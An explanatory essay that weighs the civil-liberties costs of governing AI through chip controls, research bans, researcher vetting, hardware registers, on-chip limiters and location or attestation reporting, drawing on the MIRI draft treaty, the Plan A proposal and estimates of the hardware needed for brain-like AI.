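# Civil liberties costs of governing AI through knowledge, people and activity

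## Governing AI when training needs few chips

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties and voluntary commitments that limit how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most proposals for governing the most powerful systems rely on controlling hardware. Developers train those systems on thousands of specialised processors, which are expensive and hard to hide, so a government that knows where the processors are can limit what anyone does with them. If someone found a way to train an equally capable system on a few ordinary computers, this approach would no longer work. A government that still wanted to prevent such training would have to control research, researchers and what people do on their own machines, which would put free speech, privacy, freedom of movement and academic freedom at risk.

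### What goes into an AI system

A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by running the model on examples, measuring its error, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error, many billions of times. Training has four inputs. The first is the arithmetic, usually called compute, which engineers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The second is algorithms, meaning the design of the model and the procedure for adjusting its weights. The third is the data the model learns from, and the fourth is the people who invent the algorithms and get the system to run.

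These inputs can partly replace one another. A better algorithm reaches the same ability with less arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the arithmetic needed has fallen by a factor of about three each year. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability.

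Regulators settled on compute because they can measure it. Algorithms are ideas and datasets are files that anyone can copy, but chips sit in buildings and draw power. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) puts the cost of training the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, at about $670, and that of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B in 2024 at $170 million. The power draw rose from 4,500 watts, which a house could supply, to 25.3 million watts, which requires an industrial grid connection.

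Treaty drafters have therefore repeatedly based their proposals on compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft written with the campaigner Andrea Miotti, would mainly impose that cap. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a threshold above which developers would have to submit to audits. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require monitoring of every cluster faster than 16 H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip commonly used as a unit for comparing hardware). Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre.

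### Could a gaming computer be enough?

All of this assumes that AI is still trained with deep learning, the current method, which needs many chips. Scher and colleagues concede that other methods would probably need far less compute, and that their agreement would fail if one of them succeeded. The main reason to think such a method exists is the human brain, which learns languages and does science on about 20 watts. Nobody knows the brain's learning algorithm. If someone worked it out and wrote it as software, whether chip controls still worked would depend on how much hardware the software needed.

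In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, estimates how much hardware artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need. He defines AGI as a system that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run such a system at human speed. He gives an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better. Both estimates assume that people already know how to build the system and have spent about three years making it efficient, so they don't predict that anyone will do so.

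The derivation starts from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the brain's computing power. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. Multiplying gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Byrnes thinks the low end of both ranges fits the evidence better and narrows the total to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, but Byrnes uses 1, arguing that much of what a synapse does looks like simple logic. The result is at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, compared with 8.3 × 10¹³ for the RTX 4090.

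Byrnes considers even that estimate generous, because it counts the computing power needed to copy the brain's machinery, when only the algorithm the machinery runs is needed. He compares this to imitating old video game consoles on a PC. The Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz, and a program that imitates its circuits exactly strains a PC a thousand times faster. Less exact imitations played the same games on the 25-megahertz PCs of the 1990s.

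The memory figure is the less certain of the two. Byrnes estimates that a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, and that this compresses to about a gigabyte. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 gigabytes, which the card could read 100 times a second. In 2024 Byrnes raised the upper estimate to 100 gigabytes after a reader mentioned people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised some 9,000 books, but left the headline odds unchanged. If the true figure is near 100 gigabytes, the data would not fit in the card's own memory, and most of the margin that made one PC look more than sufficient would be gone.

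Besides disputing the memory figure, Jacob Cannell, who writes on the same question, argues that a graphics card would waste most of its operations multiplying zeroes, because cards reach their top speed only on dense grids of numbers and the brain's connections are sparse. Cannell estimates the real requirement at about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, thinks memory traffic alone would require 100 cards, and argues elsewhere that training would take about 1,000. Byrnes replies that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already seems to do more thinking per operation than the cortex, so the brain's extensive storage is probably not a way to save arithmetic. The criticism still lowered the odds a little.

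The gap between them matters less for governance than it seems to, because even a start-up can buy 1,000 gaming cards. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus thought far more computing power would be needed than Byrnes did. Their median was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for a system that passes a much easier test, but that is still only the peak speed of roughly 300 H100s. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find a site with 10,000 H100s fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100.

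Training one of today's language models takes vastly more computation than a year of using it. One extrapolation puts the ratio at several hundred million. A human engineer's first twenty years take only about twenty times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work. If brain-like software kept the human ratio and ran at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, training it would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, far below the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft allows outside monitored buildings, could do this training in under seven weeks if the work can be split among them. Byrnes doubts that the ratio matters much in the end, because someone would eventually leak a trained system's weights and others could adapt them with little computation.

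### Whether the largest clusters come first

Many people who accept that efficient AGI is possible still expect the first AGI systems to be so inefficient that they barely run on the world's biggest clusters. On that view, chip controls would catch the early systems, which matter most. Byrnes replies that researchers do far more tinkering on small clusters than on giant ones. A university group that found a much better algorithm might well bring it to human level on the machines it already had, before any investor paid for more.

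Another question is how much warning there would be before such a method arrived. A reply to Byrnes's later essay *Foom and Doom 1* (2025) points out that a simple core idea can take years to turn into a working system. Thirty pages would explain most of how language models work, but developing them still took years of research. The same reply suggests that developers could combine a new method with existing models, which would make progress more gradual. Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), doubts that the need for a new method would delay progress much. Alexander asks how new it would have to be, given that today's models already descend from a series of separate discoveries, from the neural networks of the 1950s to the step-by-step reasoning of 2024.

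I̶f̶ the largest clusters do come first, chip controls buy time, though algorithms would go on improving behind them.

### Knowledge, people and activity

A government could instead use knowledge controls, which are rules on what research people may do, publish or teach, including rules that make findings secret. Under the MIRI draft, for example, a member state could not let a lecturer teach a banned training method.

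People controls are rules on who may do the research and on researchers' vetting, travel and contacts. American export law already contains one. A company needs a licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreign national, even a colleague in the same office, because the law treats the sharing as an export.

Activity monitoring means observing what people do on their devices, in their work and in their communications. A clear example is *Article IX* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which would have authorities track the jobs and whereabouts of people who once worked on restricted topics or now work close to them. The article is a version of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, but that draft mentions only their jobs.

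One control tends to lead to another. A research ban has little effect if nobody can tell whether the research is happening, so the MIRI draft supplements its ban with interviews, employment checks and auditors placed inside selected organisations.

### Measuring intrusion

Five measures make it possible to compare such different things.

- Reach: how many people the control touches, including those who have done nothing it aims at.
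- Depth: what the state learns about each person, or takes from them. A job title is little; private messages, or the right to practise a profession, are a great deal.
- Timing: whether the state acts before the conduct or after it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 an American agency can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention at all. A fine for publishing comes later, when the public has at least seen the work.
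- Recourse: what hearing a person gets, and who can overturn the decision.
- Duration: how long the control lasts, and what has to happen for it to end.

Under the MIRI draft treaty, researchers may ask the treaty's technical body to clarify or move the line between permitted and banned work, but the two articles on research give them no tribunal that could overrule the answer. Scher and colleagues envision a halt that could last decades. It is harder to tell how many people the draft would cover, because it includes those working in areas "adjacent" to restricted research, and the size of that group depends on who draws the boundary.

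### How many people

Scher and colleagues give a range of group sizes in their notes, from a small core of developers to most of the technically literate public.

| Group | Estimated size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | An Amazon lab head's figure of under 150 people trusted to build a frontier model |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, rounded up |
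| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | No derivation given |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | 1 million | Headcounts of ten firms |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions to tens of millions | Users of AI platforms and courses |

The figure of 5,000 is based on published lists of contributors to AI models. OpenAI listed 470 contributors to GPT-5, and Google listed 1,135 to Gemini 1.5. Adding the lists for Llama 3 and three Chinese models brings the total to 2,708. Scher and colleagues nearly doubled that total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which publish no usable list. The result is a sensible estimate, but only to an order of magnitude.

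The conference figure has no stated source, but it is close to the 73,260 attendances that Stanford HAI counted at selected conferences in 2024. A researcher who went to three events is counted three times, and Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) notes that such totals include people who only watched online. The totals also leave out the many capable researchers who attend no conferences.

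The estimate of one million hardware workers is the least precise. The ten headcounts add up to 896,000, and more than half of those people work for Samsung or Huawei, which also make phones and much else. Scher and colleagues suspect that only a few thousand of them are crucial researchers. For the widest group, they cite 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, and 4.8 million students of Andrew Ng's online machine-learning course. They use the world's 47 million professional software developers as a rough upper bound.

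Which row applies depends on how AI is built. Scher and colleagues expect that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, which seems right for deep learning that needs many chips. But people outside that group could develop a brain-like algorithm. Their draft would allow restrictions on brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, and they acknowledge that such a project might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. Few of those researchers would appear on the contributor list for GPT-5. A government looking for them would have to start with a much larger group, and Hugging Face alone has 1,600 times as many users as the companies have technical staff.

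## Chip controls and the argument that they intrude less

Chip controls fall mainly on companies, because few others own thousands of AI chips. Supporters conclude that such rules can restrain AI with little loss of liberty, because inspectors visit data centres rather than read researchers' email. The argument is mostly right for large data centres, but it is less convincing if the rules spread to smaller machines or if officials can see what customers do on the large ones.

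### From the factory to the off switch

Two proposals set out chip controls in detail. One is *AI 2040* (July 2026), better known as Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Without the deal, it would arrive in 2030. The group recommends this plan and considers it plausible enough to aim for. The other proposal is the MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

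Both proposals begin by locating the chips. Under Plan A, chip factories and the companies that buy their chips would register with the government and submit to inspections. Buyers would need further permission to resell the chips. The MIRI draft also covers chips sold before the treaty, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Intelligence agencies and police would look for them using supply-chain records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections on demand. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because some owners would refuse, and because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. This search is the part of chip control that most resembles ordinary policing, and it could lead officials to investigate people who have done nothing wrong.

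The next step is to confirm where each chip is, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to do so. Inspectors can visit, which could start immediately but requires access to the building, or a mechanism on the chip can attest to its location remotely. Scher and colleagues consider remote methods immature and point out that an owner could defeat some of them by not updating the chip's software. They would instead give inspectors continuing physical access. Their draft allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit is far above what a hobbyist owns, but a university laboratory could exceed it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly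 by installing purpose-built hardware there.

Operators would also have to report what they train. Under Plan A, they would enter basic facts, such as the size of each training run, in a public database, and it would have to be possible to prove that a data centre was running the code its operator claimed. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would first establish whether chips were training a new model or only running an existing one. Training runs of 10²² FLOP or more would need approval and could use only approved methods. The ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would affect more than the largest projects. Two models that anyone can download exceed that limit: DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴.

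Small owners would have to obey the FLOP limits, but inspectors would not check whether they did. At full speed, 16 H100s perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Someone with a cluster that size could therefore secretly carry out training that legally needed approval. Catching this would mean inspecting many more people.

The last step is remote halting, for which Plan A would eventually put cryptographic software on the chips that lets either the United States or China stop them at any time. Cruder kill switches would be used until the software is ready. According to *Executive summary*, a digest of the plan, countries would first declare their computing infrastructure, then pause all new training, and resume it under shared rules after long negotiations. If the deal collapsed, the two sides would destroy the computing capacity added since it began. Each could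 do so with switches controlling the other's chips, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

A foreign government could cut off a company or hospital that rents those chips, and Plan A offers no obvious way to appeal. One critic objected that the plan explains at length how each country could destroy the other's computing, but hardly at all how they would settle a dispute before that point. A co-author replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design.

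### What American rules already require

The United States adopted some chip rules of this kind in January 2026. Scott Alexander describes them in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), a defence of Plan A, which he worked on. Chipmakers must verify their customers' identities as banks do, and show that those customers verify their own customers in the same way. They must certify that the places where the chips end up are physically secure, and have an outside laboratory confirm that the chips are no faster than reported. They must also certify that customers have promised not to disclose the weights of any model trained on the chips without informing the American government.

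Alexander thinks these rules go a substantial part of the way to Plan A, and notes that the people who called Plan A tyrannical did not seem to object to them. But the government introduced them as part of a decision to let companies sell certain chips to China. Conditions on exports bind the exporter and the foreign customer, while Plan A would also register American companies that buy chips at home. The promise about weights also matters because weights are files, so a rule about disclosing them is a rule about publishing information, even if the government enforces it through chip sales.

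### Why companies would bear the burden

The usual case for chip controls comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper has nineteen authors, several of them from OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They argue that chips are a better point of intervention than data or algorithms because governments can detect them, exclude people from using them and measure what they do, and because very few firms control key steps in making them. As an argument about liberty, it goes like this:

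1. Training the most capable AI takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power, so a government can find it without watching individuals.
2. Chips are physical objects, so a government can withhold them without restricting what anyone reads, writes or teaches.
3. Regulators can measure computing power, so they can set a threshold and leave everyone below it alone.
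4. Few firms make the chips, and few hold them in large numbers.
5. The inspections and paperwork therefore fall on companies, and individuals keep their privacy and their freedom to do research.

Sastry and colleagues use the first four points mainly to show that chip controls could work. The fifth doesn't automatically follow from them. A government that can easily find a data centre can also easily find the records of everyone who uses it, and when a supply chain has few firms, whoever controls them has a great deal of power.

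The paper itself lists threats to personal privacy first among the possible unintended consequences, along with leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale and non-AI computing altogether, using chip controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs, reviewing the list of controlled hardware periodically, and adding procedural safeguards. The argument above depends mostly on the exclusion of small-scale computing. Without it, the rules would reach individuals as well as companies, and the fifth point would fail. The authors also expect better algorithms, and small specialised models with dangerous abilities, to make chip controls less effective, which would create pressure to control small-scale computing too.

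Chip controls also differ in how much they concentrate power. One option in the paper is remote enforcement through the hardware, which could give a single authority control over many machines. Another would require several parties to consent before a risky training run could start. The authors disagree about which of their mechanisms, if any, are desirable.

### The comparison with controlled medicines

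Alexander argues that people misjudge chip controls because they forget how much other regulation they live with. A rule can do harm directly, by making something expensive or unavailable, or indirectly, through its enforcement. The American ban on cocaine, for example, led to no-knock police raids and street searches. Alexander expects nothing similar from chip rules, and estimates that they would raise the price of AI chips by perhaps a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year.

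Alexander thinks the closest parallel to chip controls is the regulation of medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Their manufacturers register with the government and admit inspectors, and pharmacies do much the same. These rules are a nuisance, causing extra paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional serious shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14 and few people think the rules have turned America into a police state. Chip factories would be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies.

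Alexander estimates that the AI chip industry would go from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden to about the 95th. This estimate draws on three guesses: Alexander's own (40th to 75th), a chip expert's (20th to 95th), and the AI model Claude Fable's (60th to 97th). In all three, the industry ends up heavily regulated, but this is still far from general surveillance.

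The comparison is accurate about the factories but leaves out the customers. Each time an American pharmacy dispenses a controlled medicine, it enters the sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, so medicine control also records quite private information about individuals. Plan A's register would list companies and data centres. Whether it came to include individuals would depend on how the data centres handled their customers' data, and Alexander's critics have their best arguments on this point.

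### Open models and private use

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own computers. After 2030, Plan A would stop companies in the United States and China from training new ones. Alexander concedes that this is a real loss of freedom but denies that it requires surveillance, since the companies would stop making the models and nobody would search private computers for old ones. Open models might also disappear without a ban. The newest already cost more than $100 million to train, and a company that spent $10 billion on one in 2030 would have little reason to give it away. Safety is another reason for the ban. In 2026 the American government temporarily banned Claude Fable over fears that it could help hackers and terrorists, then let it return with extra safeguards, which a developer can't add to a model that other people already run on their own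 machines.

Plan A would ban open weights and require companies to publish their research instead, so that any company with enough chips could build a comparable model. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Alexander is less confident, because a government could adopt the ban without the duty to publish, and the public would then lose open models without gaining competition.

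Critics reply that competition between companies is no substitute for a model that a person can run privately. A medium-sized firm with the weights can keep clients' information on its own servers. Some compare open models to strong encryption. They argue that encryption benefits everyone even if few people use it, because the state can't treat each user as a suspect when ordinary people use it too, and anyone who later needs protection can switch to it. Defenders answer that only a small, technically skilled group runs models locally, and that companies with similar models would compete to offer better privacy. That competition might help, but customers would still have to trust a company and the government that inspects it.

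The larger worry is about the data centres that run AI for the public. As one critic reads Plan A, governments would have physical access to readable data passing through most of the world's AI hardware. If people consult AI about their businesses, health and politics, that access would expose far more of their lives than a factory inspection. Alexander points out that the plan would have consumer services keep no record of conversations, which would be an improvement on the present. After a gunman killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that about a dozen of its staff had discussed reporting the killer's ChatGPT account to the police months earlier, but the company's leadership had decided against it.

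The critic objects that this promise covers very little and would be easy to drop. By the critic's account, the plan caps fully record-free consumer use at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide and allows 100 billion without that protection. It also has no mechanism to make governments keep the promise, although it has elaborate ones to stop them leaving the deal. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work with much more record-free use and without the ban on open weights. The same author thinks surveillance would be worse without a deal, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. Scher and colleagues defend their own draft similarly. They accept that a government could abuse centralised chips and monitored training, but think the greater danger is that one to ten people end up controlling a superintelligence. These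 replies are a reason to prefer a deal to an unrestrained race, but they don't show that chip controls would protect privacy. The offer to drop the open-weight ban also suggests that the plan could have been milder from the start.

Another design would build the restrictions into the chips. In an online debate about limiting AI hardware, one participant proposed that AI chips costing more than about $1,000 should run only code with an approved digital signature. iPhones, Android phones and games consoles already work roughly this way, and their owners seldom complain. Nick Tarleton replied that no law imposes those locks and that people can easily buy unrestricted machines. He accepted that the important freedoms would survive if ordinary processors stayed open and only a few chipmakers had to comply. Such a lock could work without reading the owner's data, but whoever approved the signatures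 would decide which programs could run.

### Comparing like with like

Rules about chips and rules about people can both be narrow or broad. Arguments for chip controls often compare a narrow rule about chips with a broad rule about people, such as inspecting a few hundred data centres with watching every programmer, and in that comparison the chip rule is milder.

| | Narrow version | Broad version |
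|---|---|---|
| Chips | Inspect sites with more than 16 H100s | Limit or lock home computers |
| People | Check the work of about 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies | Watch the millions who know basic AI techniques |

Plan A is mostly in the top left, though it would limit consumer hardware if production grew too much.

The broad chip rule would affect nearly everyone who owns a computer, while the narrow people rule would affect a few thousand people who chose an unusual and well-paid job. The people rule can therefore intrude on fewer people, but chip rules usually intrude less on each person. An inspector who checks whether a data centre is training a model learns little about any one person, whereas an official who interviews a researcher learns about that person's work and perhaps about their colleagues.

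That advantage disappears if the inspector can read what customers type. A narrow chip rule would then expose millions of people's private conversations, even though only a few companies had to register. What officials can see matters at least as much as whether the law regulates chips or people. The least intrusive design in the table is to inspect large sites in a way that identifies training without opening customers' data. Sastry and colleagues' safeguards also point towards this design.

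### Would stopping research early spare everyone else?

A narrow chip rule may have to widen over time, and Scher and colleagues use this as an argument for restricting research as well. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now will take less than 10²², the level below which their draft requires no approval, in a little over four years. After about five years, a single 2023 gaming card could do work that takes 16 H100s today, judging by peak speed alone. A government relying on chip controls would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. They would rather stop the research while few people can contribute to it. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer design alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two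 years of ordinary progress.

This argument is serious because it considers the liberty of people who would otherwise come under surveillance later. A reader made a similar case in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, arguing that Plan A leaves researchers free to find and publish a method that needs only modest hardware. The reader wanted to penalize people for passing on such knowledge and to restrict it to researchers vetted by the government.

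One of the plan's authors answered that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' claims about safety, but was open to such limits if there was political will and someone found a way to reduce the harm. Another participant asked what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both learned an efficient method and kept it from everyone else. Each could then run powerful AI with less chance of outsiders noticing. Early secrecy might spare the public some surveillance, but it could leave two governments in control of the technology.

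A commenter in the same discussion also doubted that officials could run a narrow research ban well. The commenter imagined an American regulator with 200 staff trying to work out whether the method in an Indian company's paper on smoother conversation also made its model smarter. In this scenario, rivals copied the method before the regulator had an answer. The commenter thought such a system could slow progress by no more than a factor of two, and had more confidence that governments could control physical things such as chips and factories.

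The ban might also have to widen. Few people try to improve nuclear weapons at home, but many might work on AI algorithms independently if companies and universities had to stop, and restraining them would require wider limits on speech. The participant who proposed signed code disagreed and was about 85% confident that ending large industrial investment would be enough. That estimate depends on efficient AI needing industrial money at some stage. If a few people could develop it from theory, as Byrnes thinks possible, a ban confined to big companies would not stop them.

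Some supporters of a slowdown would restrict the supply of chips much more tightly and leave research largely alone, because researchers also need chips for their experiments. In one forecasting model from early 2026, freezing the growth of computing power at the start of 2027 would delay AI that can automate coding from 2030 to 2039. Freezing it two years later would delay such AI by only about one year.

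## Extending chip controls to personal computers

How soon chip controls would have to reach people's homes depends mostly on how quickly algorithms improve.

### When a gaming card becomes fast enough

The MIRI draft sets limits of 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run and 16 H100s for an unmonitored site. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second, so sixteen can perform 1.584 × 10¹⁶ per second. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the same figure for the draft's limit. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. If they reach 40% of their top speed, the sixteen would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If better algorithms cut the work a hundredfold, they would need about 18 days.

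Nvidia rates its RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, at 209.5 trillion operations per second, about a fifth of an H100's speed. The older RTX 4090 reaches 165.2 trillion. (Byrnes's lower figure for the 4090 leaves out the card's tensor cores, which do most of the computation in AI training.) The table shows how long each would take to train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today.

| Hardware, at 40% of top speed | Today's algorithms | 100 times more efficient | 1,000 times more efficient |
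|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 18 days | 2 days |
| One RTX 5090 | 378 years | 3.8 years | 4.5 months |
| One RTX 4090 | 480 years | 4.8 years | 6 months |

If the arithmetic needed keeps falling threefold each year, the hundredfold gain will arrive in early 2031 and the thousandfold gain in 2033. A hobbyist could then use a home computer to train a model that the draft would forbid anyone to train now. The run would take only 10²¹ FLOP, so it would be legal unless officials had lowered the thresholds.

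Limited memory might hold the hobbyist back a little longer. Rahman estimates that 16 H100s, with 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, can train a model of about 91 billion weights, so each billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes. A run of 10²¹ FLOP normally suits a model of about 3 billion weights, which would need roughly 40 gigabytes at that ratio. The RTX 5090 has 32, so the owner would need a second card or a training method that uses less memory.

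The choice of 10²⁴ FLOP makes a much bigger difference. Scher and colleagues set their limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. If the dangerous level were 10²⁷ FLOP, a single card would need a millionfold gain, which would take until 2039 at the same pace.

That pace may not last. In the online debate about limiting AI hardware, one participant thought home computers would take more than a century to become dangerous if governments halted progress in chips and algorithms when necessary. Another expected clusters too small to count as data centres to overtake today's best models within 10 to 15 years. They disagreed mainly about whether governments could stop the research.

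People could also pool their machines. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training that a developer spreads over several clusters from training by volunteers, and warn that both could make AI projects harder to detect and shut down. Rahman's model suggests that a rich developer could already exceed the legal thresholds by using many small sites. Ordinary households are much further from doing so. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest training run of this kind has reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it used specialised AI chips.

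### Registers, caps and taxes

The simplest way to control gaming cards would be to register them. Rahman recommends a register for AI chips and rates its burden on the public as low. Rahman would also require registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, but research workstations with four to eight chips fall well below that limit. So do rendering farms for animated films, because their cards use a different type of memory.

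A register that included single gaming cards would lose this advantage. About 76 RTX 5090s match the speed of 16 H100s, so the limit would have to be roughly 76 times lower than the MIRI draft's. People who play games or edit video would have to tell the government which cards they own and when they sell them. A licence would restrict them more, because an official could refuse or withdraw it. Both schemes would miss many cards that people already own or sell privately, and a list of owners doesn't show what anyone does with a card. To find that out, officials would have to enter homes or inspect machines remotely, which in the United States would run into constitutional limits on searches.

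Plan A would avoid licences for consumers. It estimates that training one leading model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do secretly. The risk would grow if AI caused an economic boom and factories made far more devices. If production were on course to roughly double, Plan A would consider cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total production and manufacturers buy and sell permits, or redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Governments could also cap only ordinary chips and leave redesigned ones unlimited.

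Without an AI boom, consumer hardware would reach that level only in the mid-2030s. Scott Alexander describes the likely result as a temporary tax that would last until manufacturers redesigned their chips. Buyers would pay more, and some would go without a new computer. But nobody would have to explain what they used their computer for, so this control reveals less about owners than any other control on private hardware.

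The weakness of a production cap is that it limits the number of devices rather than what each can do. If algorithms became a hundred times more efficient, people could train an equally capable model on 0.05–0.1% of the world's devices. Plan A's duty to publish research would spread such improvements. The cap would therefore have to tighten every year, and it could not affect the computers people already had.

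### Chips that refuse to train AI

In 2021, Nvidia sold gaming cards with a limiter that slowed them down when they mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, because miners were buying cards meant for gamers. Users had money to gain by bypassing the limiter, and they did. People who want to train AI might have the same incentive to bypass chip controls.

Training would also be harder to separate from ordinary use than mining was. Current games use the tensor cores to sharpen the picture, and one Nvidia feature, Neural Radiance Cache, trains tiny neural networks during play to calculate lighting. Blocking all training would break that feature. If the chip blocked only large training runs, it would have to distinguish a large run from many small ones, and the size limit would have to fall as algorithms improved.

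Limiting what the card can do would stop students from practising training models at home and artists from adapting an image generator to their own style. Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, argues that such restrictions weaken ownership, because the manufacturer or a government still decides how people may use something they have bought. Vipra also expects function creep, the gradual use of a power for purposes beyond the original one. A government that could monitor chips and shut them down could stop any computing it found inconvenient. A fixed limiter with no outside connection would carry less of that risk than a remote switch, but nobody could update it when algorithms improved.

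### Reporting where a chip is

Location reporting has advanced furthest in American legislation. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export. Legis1 reported that the Commerce Department would have 180 days to put the first requirements in place, and that 17 Republicans and 13 Democrats backed the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July, senators planned to include the Act in the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

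Under the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a trusted server could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay gives a maximum distance between the chip and the server. The bill would also accept regular audits at the customer's site, or certificates from an American company that controls the chips.

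Nvidia has objected to putting backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or a geofence, which disables a chip outside a permitted area.

The bill covers exports, so it would not track computers in American homes. But export rules have affected gaming hardware before. In October 2023 they stopped Nvidia from freely selling its RTX 4090 gaming card in China, and it released a slower version there. If a similar tracking rule applied to domestic sales, it would reveal roughly where a card's owner lived and where a laptop's owner travelled. Rahman notes that current chips lack the mechanisms for this and that many can't gain them through an update. A computer's location also doesn't show what it is being used for.

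### Reporting what a machine runs

A government could instead require software that reports which programs a computer runs. The computer's security chip would record the code as it loaded and sign the record, which a server would compare with a list of approved programs. Companies already use this technique, called remote attestation, to check their employees' laptops.

A report of the programs running on a private computer would reveal far more than a location. It could show that someone uses an encrypted messenger, a medical app or software for a particular religion. People who write their own programs would suffer most, since no list of approved code could include a program they had just written. The report might still fail to identify banned training, because the same general-purpose software can train a harmless model or a banned one. To tell them apart, the monitor would have to inspect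 the owner's work, including the data and calculations.

Watching internet traffic would not avoid the problem. Rahman rates monitoring by internet providers as a medium burden on the public with very little effect, because most traffic is encrypted and providers can see only its volume and destination. Capping everyone's connection speed would do more against private groups, but Rahman calls the burden extreme and advises against it.

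### Identity checks for rented computers

People who don't own a fast computer can rent one from a cloud company by the hour. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained certain large AI models. The reporting duty depended on an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later, before the department had finished the rule. The identity checks in the January 2026 chip export rules also apply indirectly to some cloud users.

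Alexander thinks identity checks on cloud customers add little to what people already accept, since a bank knows who sold its customer a $9.99 sandwich and would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. That is fair for ordinary customers who pay by card. But a cloud company also holds the customer's files and programs, so attaching a verified name to an account makes a later demand for its contents more revealing. The checks can fail if a customer borrows someone else's identity or rents in a country without them, and they don't cover training on a machine the user owns. Letting customers stay anonymous below a minimum size would spare most students and small businesses.

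### What client-side scanning suggests

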